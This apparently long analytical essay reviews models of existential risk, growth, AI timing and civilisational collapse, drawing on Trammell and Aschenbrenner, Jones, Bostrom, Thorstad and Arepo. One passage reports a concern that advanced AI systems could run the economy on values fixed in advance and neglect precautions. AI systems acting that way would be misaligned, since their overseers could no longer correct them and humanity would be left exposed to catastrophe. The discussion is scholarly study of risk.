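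With state risk, the length of the exposure matters a great deal. Suppose that the risk is 0.2 per cent a year, which is close to Ord's one in six per century. The chances of surviving a time of perils that lasts 100 or 500 years are

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If slower progress made the time of perils five times as long, humanity's chance of getting through it would fall from 82 to 37 per cent.

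Now suppose that the only danger is transition risk, and that humanity has to develop ten new technologies, each with a 2 per cent chance of destroying it. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, whether this takes 100 years or 500.

Slowing down would help if people used the extra time to make the technologies safer. If they halved the risk from each one, the chance of survival would rise to 90 per cent. Stopping for good after five technologies would have the same effect, but humanity would stagnate.

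Humanity probably faces both kinds of risk, so a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces transition risk by more than it adds in state risk. Suppose the state risk is again 0.2 per cent a year, and one last transition would eliminate it. That transition would carry a 10 per cent risk if made now, and safety research halves this risk every 20 years.

| Years of delay | Chance of surviving the delay | Transition risk by then | Overall chance of survival |
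|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 96% | 5% | 91% |
| 50 | 90% | 1.8% | 89% |
| 100 | 82% | 0.3% | 82% |
| 500 | 37% | Practically zero | 37% |

The best delay is a little under 20 years, and it raises the chance of survival by only about one percentage point. Waiting a century is worse than not waiting at all. But if the state risk were ten times lower, the best delay would be about 80 years, and it would raise the chance of survival to 98 per cent.

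### Why richer societies might become safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with state risk alone, where the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. It also assumes that technology advances along a fixed path. Adding up the yearly risks over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

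Doubling the speed of progress halves the time humanity spends at each level of technology, so it also halves X. If X was 0.4, the chance of survival rises from 67 to 82 per cent. Halting progress permanently keeps the yearly risk at its present level, which makes X infinite and an eventual catastrophe certain. Speeding up may make the next few decades more dangerous, but only because it brings forward dangers humanity would face anyway.

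This assumes that the path leads somewhere safe. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, who stands for society's decisions as a whole. Let A be the most that people could consume with the available technology, and let x be the share that the planner lets them consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. Consumption and yearly risk are then

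C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

where δ̄, α and β are constants. Because α is positive, better technology is more dangerous if precautions stay the same. Because β is greater than α, society can always lower the risk by keeping its consumption constant and putting all its gains into safety.

As society gets richer, the planner spends more on safety because the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, while the benefit of staying alive to enjoy the future does not shrink in this way. The parameter γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1.5, the benefit of consuming another 1 per cent halves each time people become four times richer.

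At first, people are too poor to give up anything for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Later, their precautions more than offset the extra danger, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner does not need to care much about the distant future.

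They illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in about 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. In it, the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year and peaks in about 25 years' time, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, their formulas imply that the risk would halve about every 170 years, so around nine-tenths of the remaining danger would come after the peak. Society would eventually give up nearly all of its potential consumption for safety, although people would still get richer by 0.8 per cent a year.

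Some evidence suggests that societies behave like this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and a sharp rise in alternative energy research. But health spending mostly protects the people who pay for it, while a country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the whole cost of protecting everyone. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant spending because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also reduces smaller dangers.

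### When the result fails

In the model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is just too slow for the total risk over time to stay finite. If γ is less than 1, the risk never falls to zero. Most of the economic estimates that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite put γ above 1. The condition that β is greater than α is equally important, because without it people could make themselves safe only by reducing their consumption to nothing. In an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, catastrophe could also be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yielded less and less.

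Progress that never stops can also be too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If technology grows in proportion to tᵏ, then with the simulation's values, k must be greater than 5 for the risk to fall fast enough. In Jones's model of research, k is only a third when the population is small and stable, so knowledge would keep growing, but too slowly.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that society chooses its precautions well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. The yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A, the level of technology, grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is less than 1, the total risk over all time is finite. If faster progress raises k above 1, the total becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. International treaties may be a real example, since faster research does not make negotiators work faster.

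Actual policy also seems far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments do much too little about existential risk, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI systems will run the economy with values that were fixed before anyone understood that growth increases the danger. Those systems might then never take the precautions that the model predicts.

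Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. Their result also applies only to progress across the board. Speeding up vaccine development while holding back the tools for engineering diseases could well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything.

### Does it matter how fast people experiment?

If inventing is dangerous in itself, working faster could increase the danger, because rival laboratories might cut corners. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent ζ to describe this. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly transition risk by 2 to the power ζ and halves the number of years. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel out. Going faster is safer if ζ is less than 1 and more dangerous if it is more than 1.

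Suppose that ζ is 2, and that humanity needs another 100 years at today's pace to reach safety. State risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and transition risk is 0.4 per cent a year at today's pace.

| Pace | Years needed | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% |
| Today's | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Half of today's | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 67% |
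| A tenth of today's | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 35% |

Moderately slower progress is best in this case, but near-stagnation is worse than doubling the pace. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the same conclusion from the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025): the safest growth rate may be limited, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The abstract of that version adds that the safest rate "may easily be high". Without state risk, a complete halt would be safest, because nobody would ever run the remaining risks.

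Good policy can make speed less dangerous. A system that monitors sewage for new diseases costs the same whether it protects against one risky experiment or ten, so running the experiments at the same time lowers the cost of protection per experiment. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings.

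### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster progress did increase the risk of extinction, people might think the benefits were worth it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should keep developing AI rapidly and when it should stop, given that AI might greatly increase growth and might also kill everyone.

The answer depends heavily on γ. Suppose that people now consume ten times the minimum that makes life worth living, and that AI would make them 50 times richer if it did not kill them. If γ is 1, the value of consuming C times that minimum is ln C. Becoming 50 times richer raises this value from 2.3 to 6.2, so people should accept a risk of death of up to 63 per cent. If γ is 2, the value is 1 − 1/C, which rises only from 0.9 to 0.998, so they should accept a risk of no more than about 10 per cent. Even unlimited wealth would hardly raise this limit, because the value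 can never exceed 1.

*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, describes Jones's result in similar terms. People who are very averse to risk should be very cautious about developing AI just to get richer, but they might accept much more risk if AI helped them live longer. If it doubled their remaining years, they could accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent even without getting richer.

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a planner in Jones's model with γ above 1 develops technology to a certain level and then stops for good. In their own model, a planner with the same preference keeps the economy growing and spends more on safety. The planners choose differently because halting is safe in Jones's model, where risk comes only from development, while in theirs the existing dangers remain after a halt. A society that paused only AI would be somewhere between the two models. It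 would still face nuclear war and engineered diseases, but it could work on those by other means.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also weighs delay against risk, but asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes, and a superintelligence might prevent that. Import AI (2026) quotes his reply, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", to those who say that building it would kill everyone.

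If people have 40 years left on average and successfully developing superintelligence would give them 400, developing it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below 90 per cent. In Bostrom's models, a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting even after accounting for safety research, quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. In many cases, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Pausing at that point makes sense if safety researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study.

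Someone who gives future generations equal weight could reach the opposite conclusion. If success would lead to a billion years of civilisation, a century's delay would use up only one ten-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than one in ten million and added no other danger. But at a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, a century's delay would add an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. On this view, state risk is almost the only good reason to hurry. Bostrom says in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the original plan was to analyse this perspective too, but that he has left this for future work.

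In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label is a little unfair because Bostrom also recommends a pause, but a plan to race ahead and then stop requires developers who have just won the race to agree to wait.

### Will the time of perils ever end?

Hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if a safer one follows. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad (2023) doubts that one will, and argues that if no safer period follows, a high level of risk makes reducing risk less valuable.

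In the simplest version of the argument, every century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk r is 20 per cent in every century, the whole future after this century is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 if r is 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting the present century, where v is the value of one century. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. A pessimist and an optimist about risk should value this equally, and neither should think it overwhelmingly important.

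Thorstad shows that this changes if the risk is high for N centuries (the "time of perils") and then falls sharply. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent a century during the time of perils.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
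| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Slower progress therefore makes humanity less likely to get through the time of perils. It also reduces the value of surviving the present century, because more dangerous centuries follow. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has good reason to go to great lengths to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

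Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer later are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how this would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but would not soon protect against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which could follow people there. Some safety technologies are also dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also direct them towards it.

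Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for later safety, but objects that Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology. In the newer model, risk depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection. The change doesn't address Thorstad's other objection, that each country will leave others to pay for safety and that politicians rarely look beyond the next election.

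Others expect specific technologies to reduce the risk. According to *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman thinks the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will make us immune to natural disasters. But natural disasters are only a small part of the danger. Ord puts the risk from them at one in 10,000 per century.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) give a political reason to expect safety. They argue that a system of global governance will probably emerge within a few centuries, either as a world state or as a union of states with institutions strong enough to settle disputes. Several theories of international relations predict this for different reasons: nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to rely on their own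 defences, trade makes war more expensive, and, according to the political scientist Alexander Wendt, only a world state can guarantee people the recognition they want.

Thorstad argued that unity would make little difference. The largest countries already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, and many others contain at least 5 per cent, so a united world would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as any of these countries has. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit of a world system would be to remove the causes of war and arms races, which would reduce the danger even if its leaders cared no more about extinction than leaders do now. For example, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tonnes of weaponised smallpox, and they see the 1979 release of anthrax from the programme as a sign that rivalry leads states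 to neglect safety.

This is a good answer to Thorstad's calculation, but it does not show that the safety would last. Jebari and Adler claim only that the following centuries and perhaps millennia would be survivable, and accept that their argument may not support a future of a billion years. Suppose that perils last two centuries, a world system then removes all risk for a thousand years, and the risk afterwards returns permanently to 20 per cent a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth only about a quarter of a century of human life, compared with 16 centuries if the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent. A world system that did last might also become the permanent ban on expansion that Hanson fears, which Jebari and Adler do not consider because they write only about extinction.

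Still, reducing risk can be very valuable even if we aren't sure that the time of perils will end. If there is a one in ten chance that it will last two centuries and give way to a risk of 0.01 per cent a century, that possibility alone makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth about 16 centuries of human survival. Thorstad's argument succeeds against people who are confident that the risk will stay high, but it is much less troubling for people who are unsure.

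### Which kinds of stagnation are dangerous?

The form stagnation takes matters as much as the fact that progress has stopped. If technology stopped advancing near today's level, people would keep their present weapons without developing much better defences. At an extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving about 350 years. It could last far longer if a world government destroyed the weapons and prevented anyone from rebuilding them.

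Survivors of a collapse would be fairly safe from extinction as long as they did not rebuild. Most of the danger from technology would be gone, since subsistence farmers cannot build nuclear weapons. Natural risks would remain, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit for those risks implies at least an even chance of surviving for 600,000 years.

Repeated collapses would keep returning humanity to the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If each such century carried an 18 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving ten of them.

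A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* points out that a deliberate halt offers the most protection if the present risk is low and the danger ahead is very high. Suppose that stopping now would fix the risk of extinction at 0.01 per cent a year, while continuing would mean a 50 per cent chance of extinction this century, followed by almost perfect safety. Stopping would give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving the century, and a better chance of survival than continuing would for about 6,900 years. After that, the halted world would be more likely than not to have died out, and the world that took the risk would have the better chance.

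## How bad is a long dark age compared with extinction?

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole.

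Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors would recover. Suppose that humanity's future has an expected value F, so large that the deaths in the war make little difference to the total, and that a share s of it remains after 99 per cent of people die. The war then destroys (1 − s)F, and killing the last 1 per cent destroys the remaining sF. The second loss is greater only if s is more than a half. If s is 0.9, the second loss is nine times the first, and Parfit is right. But if s is 0.1, the war has already destroyed 90 per cent of the future's expected value before the last survivors die, so the ordinary judgement is right.

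Parfit was thinking of a billion years on Earth. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, the forum writer Arepo (2025) makes a similar comparison that includes space. Humanity might die out within decades, survive on Earth for about 600 million years until the planet becomes uninhabitable, or settle the stars and live there for much of the time the universe allows. Arepo thinks the difference in value between settling the stars and staying on Earth is far greater than the difference between staying on Earth and dying out soon. If so, a permanent dark age on Earth would be much closer in value to extinction than to settling the stars.

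The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that if a collapse from which humanity never recovered removed about 99.9 per cent of future lives, we should worry about it for the same reason as extinction. It would remove that many only if humanity would otherwise have settled space. Compared with a future confined to Earth, an endless dark age would lose about half of the years of human life, because a world of 500 million farmers would have half as many people as the billion that Bostrom assumes the Earth could support sustainably.

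### What does a delay cost?

A dark age does harm even if it ends. People suffer and die, and the good things in humanity's future are delayed and become less likely to happen at all.

If the value of lives adds up, the deaths and suffering are a small part of the total. A war that killed 99 per cent of people today would end about eight billion lives, less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ that Bostrom thinks could still be lived on Earth. A dark age of 5,000 years with 500 million people would involve 2.5 trillion years of hard living, compared with 10¹⁸ years of possible human life on Earth. Many people will think this arithmetic leaves out what is terrible about such a war, and several moral views support this objection.

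Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost if humanity delays settling space. If each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support ten billion people, humanity loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives for every second of delay. Bostrom still argued that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of lives should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small share of the lives they could support, whereas extinction loses all of them. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion.

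Some of the loss from delay is permanent because the accelerating expansion of space keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. About three of these become unreachable each year.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
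| 10 million years | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |

These shares are much the same for ships travelling at only 2 per cent of the speed of light. A dark age of 5,000 years, about as long as Jehn estimated it would take to get from hunting and gathering back to industry, would put about 15,000 galaxies out of reach, or about a millionth of those we could otherwise reach. If the same dark age lowered humanity's chance of success from 50 to 49 per cent, the expected loss would be 2 per cent, as much as from a delay of 100 million years. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rejected a "grand strategy of haste", arguing that the relative loss is what matters.

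Ord's figures are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space continues to accelerate. They don't account for competition with other civilisations. In the grabby aliens model, our descendants could meet other civilisations in 200 million to two billion years, so they might lose territory to them after a very long delay. A delay of a few thousand years would also make little difference to how much territory they lost.

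### Recovering and then succeeding

The largest cost of a dark age is therefore likely to be a lower chance of ever reaching a great future. Suppose that such a future is worth V, and that every other outcome is worth so little beside it that we can count it as nothing. Let P₁ be the chance that humanity reaches it from today, r the chance that civilisation recovers after a collapse, and P₂ the chance that a recovered civilisation then succeeds. The expected value of the future is

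today: P₁V

after a collapse: r × P₂ × V

after extinction: 0

A collapse costs P₁V − rP₂V, and extinction costs P₁V. Dividing one by the other gives the cost of a collapse as a share of the cost of extinction:

1 − rP₂/P₁

The value of the great future cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it. The table shows the result for different chances of recovery and different prospects afterwards.

| Chance of recovery (r) | Second attempt 20% better | Equally good | Half as good | A quarter as good |
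|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −14% | 5% | 53% | 76% |
| 0.9 | −8% | 10% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

A negative cost means the collapse improves humanity's long-term prospects, which could happen if the survivors' descendants became much more careful than we are.

Once recovery is likely, the quality of the second attempt matters far more than the exact chance of recovering. In the table, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the loss by at most six percentage points, whereas halving P₂ raises it by more than 40 points. Arepo found that people who study collapse have written a reasonable amount about recovery but almost nothing about what happens afterwards. Arepo guesses that they assume humanity can repeat whatever it has done once.

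A civilisation that recovered from collapse might still create less value than ours would have. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* assumes that technology would almost certainly recover and examines whether values and political systems such as democracy, equality and secularism would return too. If the second civilisation were as likely as ours to reach the stars but would create only half as much value there, a collapse with a 90 per cent chance of recovery would lose 55 per cent as much expected value as extinction.

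### What if another species takes over?

Extinction may not leave the Earth with nothing, since another intelligent species might evolve. Measure value so that a great future is worth 1, and suppose that after human extinction there is a chance e that another species achieves one. The expected values become

today: P₁ + (1 − P₁)e

after a collapse: rP₂ + (1 − rP₂)e

after extinction: e

The loss from a collapse is now (P₁ − rP₂)(1 − e), and the loss from extinction is P₁(1 − e). Both have shrunk by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

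This assumes that whenever humanity fails, it dies out early enough for another species to try. In an endless dark age, people might occupy the planet until it was too late for another species. If P₁ is 0.5 and e is 0.2, our present prospects are worth 0.6, extinction leaves 0.2, and the endless dark age leaves 0. The dark age would then be one and a half times as bad as extinction, a loss of 0.6 compared with 0.4.

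The weight this deserves depends on e, and estimates of e are little more than guesses. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Arepo's work, assumed that a new intelligent species would take 132 million years on average to appear, based on the 66 million years since the last mass extinction. If a billion years are available, the chance that none would appear is 0.05 per cent. Arepo replied that the Earth may suit intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years, which raises that chance to between 2 and 47 per cent by Grilo's method. Bostrom adds that a successor species is less likely if the catastrophe also kills the great apes, and that it might lack the qualities we value in ourselves.

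### Why the second attempt could be worse

Even a civilisation as capable as ours would start at a disadvantage, because it would have to live through dangers we have already survived. Arepo dates the time of perils from the first nuclear explosions in 1945, so 80 years of it are behind us. Suppose it lasts 120 years, with a 0.1 per cent risk of collapse each year. Our chance of getting through the remaining 40 years would be 0.999⁴⁰, or 96 per cent. A new civilisation's chance of getting through all 120 would be 0.999¹²⁰, or 89 per cent.

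A civilisation that rebuilds after a collapse might also progress more slowly. Arepo imagines people who live on the fruit of a very tall apple tree, picking whatever their ladders can reach. If their civilisation falls, their successors must start again with short ladders when the lower branches are already bare. Arepo calls this slowdown "friction" and multiplies the length of the time of perils by it. At a friction of 4, the next civilisation would need 480 years to get through a period that takes ours 120.

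This table gives the loss from a collapse as a share of the loss from extinction, using Arepo's equation and assuming that recovery is certain.

| Friction | 0.1% risk a year | 0.3% | 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slower than ours) | 8% | 21% | 72% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 | 36% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 16 | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At the highest risk, a collapse would be almost three-quarters as bad as extinction even with no friction, because the new civilisation would have to repeat the first 80 years.

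Arepo thinks it is extremely hard to estimate friction even to within orders of magnitude, so the table shows what follows from different guesses. A commenter on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* pointed out that bare branches mainly make it harder to rebuild the ladders. Once people have tall ladders again, they can reach as high as their predecessors did. Arepo conceded this fault in the parable. The equation depends on a different claim, that shortages would still slow a civilisation down after it had regained modern technology, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

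The yearly risk might change too. Another commenter suggested that a society with fewer non-renewable resources would have to become more sustainable, which might make it safer. Arepo (2023) notes in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* that later civilisations would have at least one disaster to learn from, though they would also have to survive their own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis.

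### Arepo's models of repeated collapse

The friction table allows each civilisation only one chance, but a civilisation that collapses twice might recover twice. Arepo therefore built models in which humanity moves between states. It may be preindustrial, industrial, in the time of perils, or multiplanetary, meaning that it has at least two settlements that could survive independently. It eventually becomes either extinct or interstellar, and Arepo treats an interstellar civilisation as permanently safe. The models are Markov chains, so each state has a fixed set of probabilities for what comes next.

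In the cyclical model, these probabilities are the same however many times civilisation has fallen. Suppose that a time of perils ends in success with probability 0.4, extinction with probability 0.2 and collapse with probability 0.4, and that civilisation recovers from nine collapses in ten. The chance P of ever succeeding includes the chance of succeeding after a collapse, so

P = 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 × P

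which gives P = 0.625. A collapse reduces this to 0.9 × 0.625, so it costs exactly 10 per cent of what extinction costs. In a purely cyclical model the second attempt is always as good as the first, and a collapse matters only because recovery might fail.

In the decay model, the probabilities can worsen with each collapse, for example as fuels and phosphorus run out. Suppose that every attempt after ours succeeds with probability 0.2 and collapses with probability 0.6. The chance of ever succeeding after a recovery, P₂, is then 0.43, compared with 0.56 from today, and a collapse is 30 per cent as bad as extinction. Each later attempt is half as likely to succeed as ours, but the figure is well below 55 per cent because P₂ includes the chance of succeeding on the third or any later attempt.

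The perils-focused model goes further and treats each year of technological progress as a separate state, so it can count smaller setbacks. In Arepo's example, the risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, and an economic depression sets progress back by ten years. Those ten extra years of exposure add about 2 percentage points to the risk. If such a catastrophe would lower the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the long-term value of the future by about 0.4 per cent.

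Arepo turned these ideas into two calculators. The simple one is close to the cyclical model but gives later times of perils different probabilities from ours. The full one lets prospects change with each collapse and follows progress year by year. The table shows the results for Arepo's estimates and for those of David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters. Losses are again shares of the loss from extinction.

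| Estimate | Chance of becoming interstellar from today | The same chance from a preindustrial state | Cost of falling to a preindustrial state | Cost of falling to an industrial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple model | 52% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arepo, full model, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Arepo, full model, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Denkenberger, full model | 62% | 45% | 0.27 | 0.09 |

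These inputs are personal guesses, and the full calculator needs about 65 of them. Arepo claims no special expertise about them and warns against taking any single output too seriously. Three of the four rows also come from the same person, so the agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks.

The results are more useful for showing what the disagreement is about. In the simple model, humanity has a 23 per cent chance of becoming interstellar from a preindustrial state and a 28 per cent chance once it reaches a later time of perils, so its chance of getting from the first to the second must be about 82 per cent. The 28 per cent is only 54 per cent of our current 52 per cent chance, so most of the 0.56 comes from what happens after recovery. In Arepo's optimistic case, by contrast, falling to an industrial state does almost no damage, and nearly all the damage from a deeper fall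 comes from the chance that industry never returns. Denkenberger's figures show the same pattern less strongly.

The simple model's figures would also reverse Parfit's ranking. If the war that killed 99 per cent of people left the survivors in a preindustrial state, it would destroy 56 per cent of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors as well would destroy the remaining 44 per cent. On Denkenberger's figures, Parfit's ranking would be right, though the loss from killing the survivors would be less than three times the loss from the war.

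Artificial intelligence fits these models badly because it might bring lasting safety or extinction soon after people develop it, and the calculators do not treat it separately. Arepo accepts that the argument about dwindling resources would be irrelevant if human-level AI arrived in little more than a decade and then either killed everyone or solved all our other problems. The damage from a collapse matters more if we are less sure that this will happen.

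Arepo also argues that humanity could lose nearly all of its future through a series of collapses, none of which was an existential catastrophe in the strict sense of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Each collapse could lower the chance of success without ending it. Greaves's definition handles this case better because it counts the share of expected value that each event destroys.

### If creating new people has no value

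The calculations so far assume that it is good to create happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and never being born is not bad for anyone. People who hold this view can still care about future people who will exist whatever we do. In the discussion of *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, one reader argued that a nuclear war would harm the people it prevented from being born. Another replied that these people are merely possible, and no more exist than Sherlock Holmes does. Parfit rejected person-affecting views, though he did not think never existing harms anyone. He held that we can have a duty to make the world better even if failing to do so would harm no particular person.

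If we count only the people alive at the start of a war, one that kills 99 per cent of them is about 99 per cent as bad as one that kills everybody. The survivors' hunger and grief could even make it worse than a painless extinction. Whether civilisation recovers in 5,000 years makes no difference to anyone alive during the war.

Other kinds of stagnation would seem much less serious, unless they prevent progress that would have extended people's lives. A population that shrinks because people choose small families harms only those who live with the results, such as a shortage of workers to look after the old. A plateau kills nobody, but existing people could lose many years of life they would otherwise have gained. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that there is an even chance that new technology would raise this to 400. Their life expectancy is then 220 years. They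 would lose all 220 if extinction happened today, and 180 in a plateau, which is 82 per cent as much. If the chance of such long lives were one in ten, the loss from a plateau would be 47 per cent of the loss from extinction.

A collapse would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives were hard but worth living, the collapse would not have made them worse off. But many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones, and on their view a long dark age full of misery could be worse than extinction.

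The philosopher James Lenman, whose view Bostrom mentions in a note, argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided this does not happen too soon. If he is right, a longer dark age is little better than a shorter one, and how well people live in it matters far more than how many generations it lasts.

### When a stagnant world is worse than none

The cost formula counts endless stagnation as worth nothing. To give it some other value S, on a scale where a great future is worth 1, we can write the cost of a collapse as

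1 − [rP₂ + (1 − r)S]/P₁

If recovery is impossible, r is 0 and the cost is 1 − S/P₁. Stagnation is then worse than extinction if S is negative. S could be negative if most people would have been better off never existing, for example under a cruel regime that nobody could overthrow.

A collapse with a good chance of recovery is worse than extinction only if the stagnant world that might follow is very bad. If r is 0.9, P₁ is 0.5 and P₂ is 0.25, S would have to be below −2.25, which means the stagnant world would be more than twice as bad as the great future is good. That is hard to believe if happiness and suffering count equally, because a stagnant world has only one planet and the great future has billions of galaxies.

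*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* reports an argument that some amounts of suffering may be so bad that no amount of happiness could justify them. If so, S and the great future cannot be measured on one scale, and the formula does not apply. The worst future would be the one with the most extreme suffering, which might be a dark age, a tyranny or a galactic civilisation.

Animals complicate the comparison further. According to the same post, non-human animals probably dominate the value of today's world because there are so many of them, and their average welfare is probably negative. A world that stagnated at today's level and kept its factory farms could then be worse than an empty one. Human extinction would end factory farming, but wild animals would still starve and be eaten. A dark age would probably have smaller farms and just as little help for wild animals. Only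 an advanced civilisation could do much for wild animals, and Bostrom suggests that one that never did might count as a flawed realisation.

Such a civilisation might also make things worse. A reader of *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* objected that settling the stars could be much worse than staying on Earth if it spread wild-animal suffering. Arepo found it hard to imagine that settlers with so much control over their surroundings would fill other worlds with anything like wild animals, but could picture planet-wide factory farms or an economy of digital minds driven by fear.

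If the expected value of expansion is negative, the ranking reverses, and extinction is better than a long dark age. Extinction prevents the bad future entirely, while a collapse that halves humanity's chance of expanding removes only half of the expected harm and causes a great deal of suffering in the meantime. Few people would accept this conclusion with confidence, since it depends on predicting what beings very different from us will value over billions of years.

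### When staying at home is nearly as good

At the other extreme, a stagnant world might hold most of the value humanity could achieve. Someone could think that a billion years of good lives on Earth matter enormously, and that repeating them around other stars adds little. On that view, a comfortable plateau might have an S of 0.9.

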